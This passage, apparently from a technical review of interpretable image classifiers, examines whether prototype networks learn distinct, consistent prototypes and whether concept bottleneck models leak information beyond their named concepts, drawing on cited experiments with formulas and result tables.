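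Researchers also face the ambiguity of pictures when they name a unit or a sparse autoencoder's feature from the images that activate it. The misplaced boxes are more specific to prototype networks, because they come from a display method that many of these networks took from ProtoPNet. Designers can replace that method.

Prototype networks are distinctive because their designers offer the similarity judgement as the reason for the prediction. An error in that judgement therefore undermines the explanation even when the prediction is right. A person looking at birds can at least notice when the network matches a head to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where researchers may hope to learn new signs of a disease from the network and would have no easy way to recognise a false match.

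## Are a model's prototypes distinct from one another?

Prototypes in the same model often overlap. ProtoPNet gives each bird species ten prototypes, but several may match the same part of the bird. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a species with six of its ten prototypes on nearly identical patches of wing. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten fall on the background.

Overlapping prototypes make an explanation look better supported than it is. If six wing prototypes each add 4 points to a species' total, the display lists six pieces of evidence worth 24 points, but a birder would count them as one. An odd shadow on the wing could also weaken all six at once.

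ProtoPNet's cluster and separation costs don't prevent a class's prototypes from duplicating one another. If the wing best identifies a species, all of that species' prototypes can lower the penalty for wrong classifications by matching the wing.

### Prototypes that are never the closest

Gautam and colleagues, who developed KMEx, describe a prototype as "ghosted" if it is not the closest prototype to any training image. With $K$ classes and $L$ prototypes per class, the ghosted share is

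$$1 - \frac{\text{number of prototypes that are closest to at least one training image}}{KL}.$$

They measured it in models that compare whole images. The table gives the share for ProtoPNet and for ProtoVAE, whose training penalty favours perpendicular prototypes.

| Dataset | ProtoPNet ghosted share | ProtoVAE ghosted share |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.580 | 0.012 |
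| SVHN | 0.490 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.165 | 0.000 |
| STL-10 | 0.221 | 0.642 |
| QuickDraw | 0.156 | 0.561 |
| CelebA | 0.695 | 0.335 |

On MNIST, about 30 of ProtoPNet's 50 prototypes were never the closest to any training image, and the same was true of about 28 of 40 on CelebA. KMEx had no such prototypes on any dataset, which its k-means clustering almost guarantees.

A ghosted prototype can still affect ProtoPNet's predictions. ProtoPNet adds up weighted similarities to all its prototypes, so one that is always the second closest still contributes to the sum. In KMEx, which uses only the nearest prototype, a ghosted prototype would have no effect.

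Gautam and colleagues suggest that ghosted prototypes lie where there is little or no data. This is hard to reconcile with projection, which moves each ProtoPNet prototype onto the embedding of a real training example. The distance to that example is then zero, so no other prototype can be closer. Several prototypes can tie if they have moved onto the same example, and then only one of them is counted as the closest. If the researchers counted after projection, most ghosted prototypes must therefore be exact duplicates.

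### How similar the prototypes are to one another

Gautam and colleagues' other measure compares the prototypes directly. For each of the $N = KL$ prototypes, they calculate its similarity $s$ to every prototype, including itself. A softmax turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the shares are spread:

$$\frac{1}{N \log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H\Big(\text{softmax}\big(s(p_j,p_1),\dots,s(p_j,p_N)\big)\Big)$$

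The score is close to 0 if each prototype resembles only itself, and 1 if every prototype resembles all the others equally. With 50 prototypes, it would be about 0.18 if each had one exact duplicate and resembled nothing else. ProtoPNet scored 0.172 on MNIST, which is consistent with its ghosted prototypes being duplicates. On CelebA it scored 0.715, about what it would score if each of its 40 prototypes had 13 exact duplicates.

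The measure uses each model's own similarity function, because a single distance for all models would disadvantage some designs. But this makes scores hard to compare between models. KMEx, for example, uses negative distance. Two prototypes 1 unit apart score 0.84, but multiplying every embedding by ten lowers the score to below 0.001, even though each image still has the same nearest prototype. KMEx's scores, 0.000 on six datasets and 0.026 on CelebA, may therefore partly reflect the scale of its embedding.

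A low score also doesn't guarantee that the model uses all its prototypes. ProtoVAE scored 0.014 on CelebA, although a third of its prototypes were ghosted. The score doesn't reflect the variety that people see, either. When Gautam and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's CelebA prototypes with k-means prototypes in the same embedding, the score rose only from 0.715 to 0.717, even though k-means prototypes can display more of the labelled attributes.

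Schlinge and colleagues looked for overlap between prototypes in models that compare image patches. For each photograph, they took the five prototypes that matched most strongly and measured how far apart their best matches were in the 7-by-7 grid of patches. They also compared the directions of the prototypes' embeddings. ProtoPNet's prototypes had similar directions and often matched nearby patches. PIP-Net's prototypes compete for each patch, and their matches were almost completely separate.

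### Neural collapse and perpendicular prototypes

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute redundant prototypes to neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Late in training, a classifier can keep lowering its penalty by drawing all the examples of a class towards their average embedding $\mu_c$. The variation within the class then shrinks towards zero. If every patch of a clay-colored sparrow ends up at the same point, all ten of the species' prototypes have to go there to match anything:

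$$p_{c,k} \to \mu_c \quad \text{for every } k$$

Gautam and colleagues' results fit this account, which predicts that neural collapse should be most advanced where the network is close to perfect at its task. ProtoPNet's ghosted share was between 0.49 and 0.70 on the four datasets where its accuracy was above 92%, and between 0.16 and 0.22 on the three where its accuracy was below 89%. But easy datasets may also have less variety within each class, which would have the same effect.

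Neural collapse is a less convincing explanation for redundant prototypes when it is applied to image patches. It concerns one embedding per image, but Jia and colleagues extend it to every patch. If the collapse were complete, a wing and the branch beneath it would have the same embedding, and ProtoPNet's similarity maps would be flat. The maps have clear peaks, so the collapse can only be partial. Much of the redundancy could instead arise because nothing in ProtoPNet's training loss pushes prototypes of the same species apart.

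Earlier networks discouraged redundancy with a penalty for similar prototypes, but Jia and colleagues argue that the pressure to classify correctly can overpower it. Their model, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), makes perpendicular prototypes a strict requirement. If the columns of $U_c$ are the prototypes $u_1, \dots, u_K$ of class $c$, every training step must preserve

$$U_c^{\top}U_c = I,$$

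so each prototype has length 1 and any two are at right angles. They can't all point towards $\mu_c$. The evidence that a patch embedding $f$ gives for the class is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot f)^2,$$

where the weights $\sigma_k$ can't be negative. Training lowers each weight by a small amount at every step and stops at zero, so a prototype that contributes little disappears. Each species starts with ten prototypes, but most bird photographs activate only three.

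Jia and colleagues recognise that perpendicular prototypes may still lack separate meanings. Suppose $u_1$ responds to beaks, $u_2$ responds to wings and their weights are equal. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives two perpendicular prototypes that each respond to a mixture of beak and wing, but the sum for any patch stays the same. AMP therefore has two more penalties, one for similarity maps that spread over the photograph and one for maps that overlap.

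On CUB-200-2011, AMP reached 88.4% accuracy with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. Accuracy fell to 85.2% without the right-angle requirement and to 88.1% without the penalty on overlapping maps. The right-angle requirement evidently helps classification, but accuracy is weak evidence of whether the prototypes show different parts. More direct evidence comes from 50 people, who rated AMP's image regions as more distinct than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet.

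### Perpendicular prototypes on the same beak

Carretero and colleagues tested whether perpendicular prototypes match different places in a photograph. They removed the softmax that makes OPAL's prototypes compete for each patch, but kept the five perpendicular axes per species. They then counted how many different grid positions the five prototypes of the photograph's species matched best:

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different positions} - 1}{\text{number of prototypes} - 1}$$

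Five prototypes with their best matches at two positions score 75%.

| Dataset | Perpendicular axes only | With the softmax as well |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 77.3% | 1.7% |
| Cars | 78.7% | 1.4% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.2% | 1.0% |
| Dog breeds | 93.6% | 4.9% |
| Flowers | 72.1% | 0.1% |

Without the softmax, the five perpendicular bird prototypes matched an average of only 1.9 different positions, because right angles between prototypes don't determine where in a photograph each one scores highest. If the beak scores 5 on one prototype and 4 on another, and the wing scores 2 and 1, the beak is the best match for both, even though the prototypes are perpendicular. The softmax makes it harder for both to match the beak, because a higher value for one prototype there lowers the other's.

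Prototypes at different positions may still match the same part, since two neighbouring positions can both fall on the head. And two prototypes could reasonably share a position if one responded to the beak's colour and the other to its shape. OPAL's results also suggest that ten prototypes per species may be too many. Its accuracy on birds was 81.3% with one prototype per species, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten. With ten, some prototypes matched uninformative regions or the background.

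Lin and Wright's model, DAPL (Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning), passes the patch embeddings through ten attention heads, each of which uses its own learned weights to combine information from across the photograph. The model compares each of a species' ten prototypes with the output of only one head. An extra training term makes each head's output match its own prototypes better than it matches the other heads' prototypes.

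Lin and Wright evaluate the result with two scores based on labelled bird parts. They assign a prototype to a part if its region covers more than a fifth of that part. Coverage combines the share of prototypes assigned to at least one part with the share of parts that have at least one prototype. Diversity is

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{redundancy} + \text{imbalance}),$$

where redundancy measures how much prototypes assigned to the same part overlap, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts.

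| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare (merges similar prototypes) | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with foreground training | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

Nothing in the architecture stops two heads from learning the same pattern, although Lin and Wright write that separate heads guarantee specialisation. The heads and the extra training term raised diversity by 0.125 compared with ProtoPNet. Foreground training, which uses outlines of the bird to penalise matches on the background, added another 0.150. PixPNet has the highest diversity but by far the lowest coverage, so a high diversity score means little if few prototypes match a labelled part.

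These results don't show which remedy works best, because AMP, OPAL and DAPL use different backbones and different measures of distinctness. OPAL's comparison is the most informative because it changes one component and measures the overlap directly.

### Checking prototypes against labelled bird parts

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced the consistency and stability scores that Carmichael and colleagues used to test PixPNet. For each prototype, Huang and colleagues take the test photographs of its species, draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the best match in each, and note which of the 15 labelled parts lie inside. If $a_{ij}$ is the share of photographs in which part $i$ lies in prototype $j$'s box, the consistency of a model with $M$ prototypes is

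$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_i a_{ij} \ge 0.8\big].$$

Consistency is the share of prototypes that reach the 80% threshold for at least one part. Stability is the average share of photographs in which the box contains exactly the same parts after the researchers add random noise. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages for both scores across five backbones.

| Model | Consistency | Stability |
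|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 |

With every backbone, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo almost always matched the head, while another matched the wing, belly or feet in different images. ProtoPNet was also more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, which suggests that inconsistency isn't only a problem with how prototypes are displayed.

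Neither score measures whether prototypes are distinct from one another, because each prototype is scored separately. If all ten prototypes of every species matched the beak in every photograph, the consistency score would be 100%.

The consistency score can improve as prototypes of different species become more alike. ProtoPNet's training requires a chipping sparrow's wing prototype not to activate on the almost identical wing of a field sparrow. Huang and colleagues changed the final step so that each prototype counts only towards its own species. With a DenseNet-121 backbone, consistency rose from 52.9% to 65.3%, and the average number of similar prototypes from other species rose from 6.2 to 11.8. If two sparrow species have the same wing, similar prototypes describe them accurately, so overlap within a species is the more serious problem.

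Published scores are also hard to compare across papers. Jia and colleagues report a consistency of 56.0% for ProtoPNet, far above the highest figure in Huang and colleagues' earlier study. They also report scores between 23.4% and 26.0% for three opaque networks, which would fall within ProtoPNet's range in that study. AMP's score of 76.8% can therefore be compared with other scores in the same paper but not with those in the table above.

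Prototypes can score well even when the network wasn't trained to learn them. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) describes prototypes extracted from ordinary trained classifiers. Across four backbones, the consistency of these prototypes was 3.8 to 9.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier prototype networks. KMEx and ProtoQuant also yielded useful prototypes from an opaque network's embedding.

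Nearly all this evidence comes from CUB-200-2011. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on five datasets but measured consistency only on this bird dataset, because the other four have no part labels. Schlinge and colleagues had the same limitation. *Tell me why* adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, which has precise part labels but also consists of birds. Huang and colleagues also tested their model on PartImageNet, which labels the parts of a wider range of objects. A score based on labelled parts is harder to apply to skin lesions or x-rays, which may have no agreed list of parts.

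### Would another set of prototypes do as well?

Even if a model has ten distinct prototypes, a different ten may work too. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) approximate part of ProtoPNet's Rashomon set, the collection of models that perform almost equally well.

Searching all possible backbones and prototypes is impractical, so they freeze both and vary only the final weights $w$. Each prototype counts only towards its own class, which reduces the original bird model from 400,000 weights to 2,000. Near the best weights $w^*$, the training penalty $\ell$ is approximately

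$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^{\top} H\,(w - w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the penalty rises in each direction. If $\theta$ is the highest acceptable penalty, the acceptable weights form an ellipsoid around $w^*$. To remove prototype $j$, the method looks for a point in the ellipsoid where $w_j = 0$. The smallest possible increase in the penalty is

$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

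If this would take the penalty above $\theta$, the method reports that the prototype can't be removed.

A case with two prototypes shows how overlap affects the result. Let

$$H = h\begin{pmatrix}1 & \rho\\ \rho & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\rho$ measures how well one prototype can stand in for the other. Removing the first prototype raises the penalty by $\tfrac{1}{2}h(1-\rho^2)(w_1^*)^2$, and the second prototype's best weight becomes $w_2^* + \rho w_1^*$. At $\rho = 0.99$, removal costs only 2% as much as at $\rho = 0$. If the weights were equal to begin with, the remaining one almost doubles.

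Donnelly and colleagues found something similar in a real model. When they removed prototype 414, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two looked fairly different. Prototypes that look distinct to a person can therefore be largely interchangeable in the final step.

ProtoPNets were trained on birds, cars and dog breeds, with six backbones for each dataset. Removing up to 100 prototypes at random left test accuracy unchanged or slightly higher in all 18 cases. In a model with 2,000 prototypes, 100 would be 5%, so this doesn't show that most prototypes are dispensable.

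However, the remaining weights have to adjust when prototypes are removed. In another experiment, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to bird photographs, and 31 people each removed an average of 81 prototypes that had learned to detect the squares. Validation accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points when the researchers just set those prototypes' weights to zero, and by 0.5 points with their method, which also adjusts the remaining weights.

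A skin-lesion classifier gave a more mixed result. The researchers judged that ten of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to the method, the tenth couldn't be removed. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the model depended heavily on a prototype that made little sense to them.

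These results limit what a user can conclude from an explanation. The displayed prototypes contribute to the prediction, as Rudin requires, but an equally accurate model might use others. A wing prototype in the explanation therefore doesn't show that the wing is necessary for recognising the species.

Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that they explore only part of the Rashomon set. All their models share a backbone and choose from the same prototypes, so the full set is probably more varied. Researchers could measure how much prototypes differ between separately trained models by training several ProtoPNets from different random seeds and counting how many of their prototypes match the same parts of the same photographs.

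## Do named concepts carry only the meaning of their names?

Named concepts often carry more than the meaning of their names. In a concept bottleneck model, the score for "red beak" may also contain information about the bird's wings or its species, a problem called leakage. The name shows only which labels the researchers trained the score to predict. Prototypes have no names, so people have to work out what each one stands for.

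### Training the model and correcting its concepts

To train a concept bottleneck model, researchers need a species label and a label for every concept in each training photograph. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the concept network $g$, which here includes the backbone, and the final step $h$:

| Method | Concept network learns from | Final step learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept labels |
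| Sequential | Concept labels | Scores from the finished concept network |
| Joint | Concept labels and species labels | Scores from the concept network as it trains |

Joint training minimises

$$\sum_{i}\Big[L_Y\big(h(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\,L_C\big(g(x_i),\,c_i\big)\Big],$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph with species $y_i$ and concept labels $c_i$, $L_Y$ penalises wrong species, $L_C$ penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If $\lambda$ is small, the model can become more accurate on species by letting its concept scores drift away from their labels.

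Concept scores can be soft or hard. A soft score is usually a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.83 for "red beak", which people can read as a probability. The network produces an unrestricted number $u$, and the sigmoid function, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, maps it into that range. A hard score is the soft score rounded to 0 or 1.

A made-up example shows how a person can correct a concept's score. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for "red beak" and 0.2 for "spotted wing". The model gives species A twice the "red beak" score plus three times the "spotted wing" score, or 2.4 points. It gives species B twice the "red beak" score plus 1, or 2.8 points, so it predicts B. A birder who can see spots on the wing sets the "spotted wing" score to 1. Species A now has 4.8 points, and the prediction changes to A.

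People can also use corrections to add information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the model that an x-ray shows bone spurs. But if a birder changes a model's score for "spotted wing" from 0.2 to 1, and the original score also contained information about the bird's size, the correction erases that information. The prediction might then change for a reason the birder can't see.

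### Two kinds of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage with mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true label for concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the species. Inter-concept leakage means that the score contains more information about some other concept $j$ than the true label does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

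Task leakage means that the score contains more information about the species than the true label does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Comparing the score with the true label allows for concepts that are related in the data, as many bird attributes are.

Suppose that birds have red or grey beaks and spotted or plain wings, and that all four combinations are equally common. A model gives "red beak" a score of 0.9 for red-beaked birds with spotted wings, 0.8 for red-beaked birds with plain wings, 0.2 for grey-beaked birds with spotted wings and 0.1 for grey-beaked birds with plain wings. Rounding the score always gives the right beak colour, so the concept's accuracy is 100%. But the score also reveals whether the wing is spotted, so it contains 1 bit of information about the wing, while the true beak label contains none.

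Measuring leakage in a real model is harder, because researchers have to estimate these quantities from limited data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure it for all the concepts together:

$$I(Y;\hat{C}\mid C) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid \hat{C}, C)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. To estimate the two terms, they train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on both the true concepts and the scores. Leakage is how much the scores reduce the uncertainty. On artificial data, their estimates mostly fell as they built in less leakage. With the smallest datasets, some estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be.

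*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure of leakage, the number of points by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. Any surplus must come from leakage, unless the model has another route for information. But a model with inaccurate concept scores could leak a great deal and still stay below that best accuracy.

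### Odd or even without a 4 or a 5

Joint training was an early suspected cause of leakage because it lets the species labels influence the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues report that *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found leakage in jointly trained models and suggested training the concept network without the task labels, but they then found leakage in a model trained that way too.

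One experiment used handwritten digits from MNIST, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both were false for every image in training and testing. A concept network first learned to predict these labels. A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two soft scores. Because the true concept labels were the same for every image, a classifier that used them could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 69% of the time.

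This was possible because scores close to 0 can still differ. One digit might score 0.001 for "is a 4" and another 0.00001. The score depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4", so it indicates roughly where the image lies among the other digits. Both scores were strongly correlated with the direction in which the images varied most, and an image's position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

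Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, show the same mechanism with points on a plane. (They describe the missing digits in the original experiment as 3 and 4, but Mahinpei and colleagues removed 4 and 5.) The points form four clusters. The concept is true for the upper two clusters, and the label alternates from one cluster to the next, so knowing the concept doesn't help to predict the label. The table shows the scores if the concept network simply applies the sigmoid function to each cluster's height:

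| Height of cluster | Concept | Label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | False | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| −1 | False | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | True | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | True | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The soft score separates all four clusters, so a classifier can assign each one its label, while the hard score separates only the upper pair from the lower pair. In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, a classifier predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from soft scores and 49.5% from hard ones.

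### Does rounding the scores prevent leakage?

Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write that Mahinpei and colleagues found significantly more leakage with hard scores than with soft ones. The original results show the opposite. In the relevant experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. They divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with a random plane and called the concept true on one side and false on the other. They then predicted odd or even from a growing number of these concepts:

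| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 points |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 points |

Soft scores did better than hard ones every time. Mahinpei and colleagues note that hard concepts also beat chance, and conclude that either kind may leak. But by Espinosa Zarlenga's definitions, a hard score that always matches its concept label can't leak, because it contains the same information as the label. The hard concepts beat chance because even random divisions of the images carry some information about the digits. The difference between the soft and hard columns is therefore a better measure of leakage than the hard column alone.

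Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with missing digits and found an accuracy of 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. They conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely. The result supports this for their task, but errors in hard scores can still leak information. If a concept network wrongly detects spotted wings mainly on one species, the hard score for "spotted wing" helps identify that species in a way the true label doesn't.

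Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty. To keep it, Lockhart and colleagues run the concept network many times with different random units switched off, round each result, and use the average as the score. If 70 of 100 runs detect a pointed beak, the score is 0.7. On artificial data in which uncertainty about the concept was informative, this raised accuracy from 51.9% with ordinary hard scores to 95.2%. On the digits, accuracy stayed at 50.2%, so there was no sign of leakage. Averaging the scores without rounding them first gave 64.9%, which suggests that leakage remained.

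### Leakage from missing concepts

Leakage becomes more useful to a model when its list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues created artificial data from three independent numbers and trained a model to predict whether at least two of them were positive. Its only named concepts were whether the first number was positive and whether the second was. When these two concepts agree, they determine the answer. They disagree half the time, and the answer then depends on the third number. A model using only the true concepts has to guess in those cases, so its accuracy can be at most 75%.

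With joint training, the model was more than 90% accurate. Each concept's score predicted whether the third number was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true concepts contain no information about it and would give 0.5. An unnamed unit added for the missing concept didn't reliably learn it, and the named scores still predicted that concept with an AUC of almost 0.7.

The leakage also distorted the explanation. The final step gave the first concept more importance than it had in the rule that produced the labels. Similarly, a doctor who saw a large weight on "increased tremors" might conclude that tremors are strong evidence of a disease, when the weight partly reflects other information in the score.

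But Mahinpei and colleagues also see a use for leakage. If soft scores predict the label much better than hard ones, the list of concepts is probably incomplete, and experts can look for one to add.

### Which parts of the image affect a concept's score?

A concept score can also depend on the wrong part of the image. Sinha and Zhang report that the relevance maps in "Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?" highlighted the concept's location but also irrelevant areas such as the background. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this to show that accurate concept scores can rely on more than the concept's features. Relevance maps are imperfect evidence, but Sinha and Zhang's survey also describes an experiment that did not use them. Researchers hid the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still gave scores for it.

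The second result doesn't prove that the model learned the wrong concept. A birder who can identify a bird from its head can infer the colour of a hidden wing. But a user who sees a high score for "red wing" will probably assume that the model detected a red wing in the photograph, and will be wrong if the score comes from the head.

### Concepts from vision-language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent models take their labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. CLIP, for example, can measure how close a photograph's embedding is to that of the words "red beak". Others can answer yes-or-no questions about a photograph or draw a box around the beak. Researchers then train a concept network on the results.

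Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested whether these labels can replace human ones. They gave every model the same list of concepts for each of three datasets: simple rendered objects (Shapes3d), celebrity faces (CelebA) and birds (CUB-200-2011). Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text descriptions, labelled the birds well. On average, 97% of the labels it assigned were correct, and it found 90% of the cases where a concept was present. On the rendered objects, the researchers judged CLIP the best, but only 32% of its labels were correct and it found only 30% of the cases. They suspect that these artificial images were too different from its training data.

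The next table compares a model trained on human labels with two that used vision-language models. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well each model predicts the final label. To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues start with the concepts least related to the label and add the others one by one. At each stage, they measure how much better the model's concept scores predict the label than the true concepts do. They average these improvements and scale the result to a maximum of 1.

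| Dataset | Source of concept labels | F1 for final label | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | People | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
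| | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Several AUCs are well below 0.5, the usual value for guessing, so the scale may not be the standard one, but the comparison between models is still clear. On all three datasets, the CLIP-based model predicted the final label about as well as the model with human labels, although its concept scores were much less accurate.

On birds, its leakage was almost zero, which is puzzling because if the scores don't match the concepts, information about the species must reach the final step in some other form. The measure probably misses this information because it counts only what the scores add to the true concepts, which already identify birds very well and leave little to add. A leakage score of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

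Debole and colleagues used small, inexpensive vision-language models, and larger ones would probably produce better labels. In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 supplied labels that the concept network could learn fairly well. But better labels alone won't prevent leakage, since even the model with human labels had a leakage score of 0.41 on CelebA.

### Roman law as an explanation for photographs

Some models can make predictions that don't depend on what their concepts mean. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. Many recent models calculate the concept scores as weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, and the class scores as weighted sums of the concept scores. The two steps are equivalent to one weighted sum, so with enough concepts the model can reproduce an ordinary classifier, as Schmalwasser and colleagues showed for random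 scores.

Tapli and colleagues tested 100 classes of everyday photographs from ImageNet, replacing the concepts with terms from Roman law and then with random strings of letters. Accuracy stayed above 85% in both cases. An explanation might therefore give a term unrelated to the photograph, such as "jurisprudentes", as a reason for its classification.

To fix this, they add a non-linear layer to the concept network, so that the two steps no longer collapse into one. Accuracy was then about 25 percentage points lower with random strings as concepts than with relevant concepts. They take this as evidence that the model now depends on its concepts. It does depend on them more than before, but it must still have classified more than half the images correctly with meaningless concepts, where guessing would get 1% right. The concept network in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment also had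 non-linear layers and still leaked information.

The extra layer lowers accuracy even when the concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues recovered some of the loss by also training the final step to imitate an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. They acknowledge that the imitation could introduce leakage and leave this for later research.

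They also propose a way to check a list of concepts before training. A vision-language model measures the similarity between each photograph and each concept, and a softmax turns the 100 highest similarities into shares. The entropy of these shares is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 fit equally well. On ImageNet photographs, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The difference was much smaller on bird photographs, where it was 4.31 for human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The test can reject an absurd list, but it can't detect leakage because it doesn't examine the trained model's scores.

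### Restricting what a score can contain

Several remedies directly limit the information in each score. Ordinary training requires the score for "red beak" to predict whether the beak is red, but doesn't stop it from containing other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the requirement that the concept also predict the score. In the example with four kinds of bird, red-beaked birds scored 0.9 if they had spots and 0.8 if they didn't. A red beak alone isn't enough to predict which of the two scores a bird gets, so this training would push the scores together and remove the information about spots.

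Kalampalikis and colleagues instead restrict which concepts can affect each prediction. A designer draws a graph of permitted links, and the model sets all other connections to zero. In their example with pictures of clothing, the class "T-shirt" depends directly on only one concept, "tops", so a score for shoes or for the season can't influence it.

The graph also makes corrections easier, because a user can trace a wrong prediction back to a few concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues say the design reduces leakage by blocking unintended routes. But information can still leak along a permitted link. For example, "tops" also leads to "pullover" and "shirt", and a soft score for "tops" could be slightly higher for T-shirts than for pullovers.

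### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody has labelled "scales". If its final step receives only the named concepts, it can't use other useful information in the photograph. He expects most people to reject a model that is much less accurate, even if it is easier to understand.

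His alternative is "benign leakage". He divides each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual part $R_i$, which it leaves alone. Two conditions have to hold approximately:

$$I(Y;R\mid C) \approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

$$I(Y;\bar{C}_i\mid R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})$$

Here $X$ is the photograph, $R$ is all the residual parts together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the residual parts to contain everything useful in the photograph that the named concepts miss. The second, localisation, requires the part that a person can correct to contain the information about the species that only concept $i$ provides.

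To encourage this, he adds a training term that replaces all the concept scores with their true values and penalises the model if it then predicts the wrong species. The final step has to learn to respond to corrected concepts and use the residual parts for the rest.

He tested the method on birds with only 22 named concepts. One model used those concepts alone, with independent training. The other also had 500 unnamed numbers, which could carry any information from the photograph:

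| | Named concepts only | With 500 unnamed numbers and the extra training term |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

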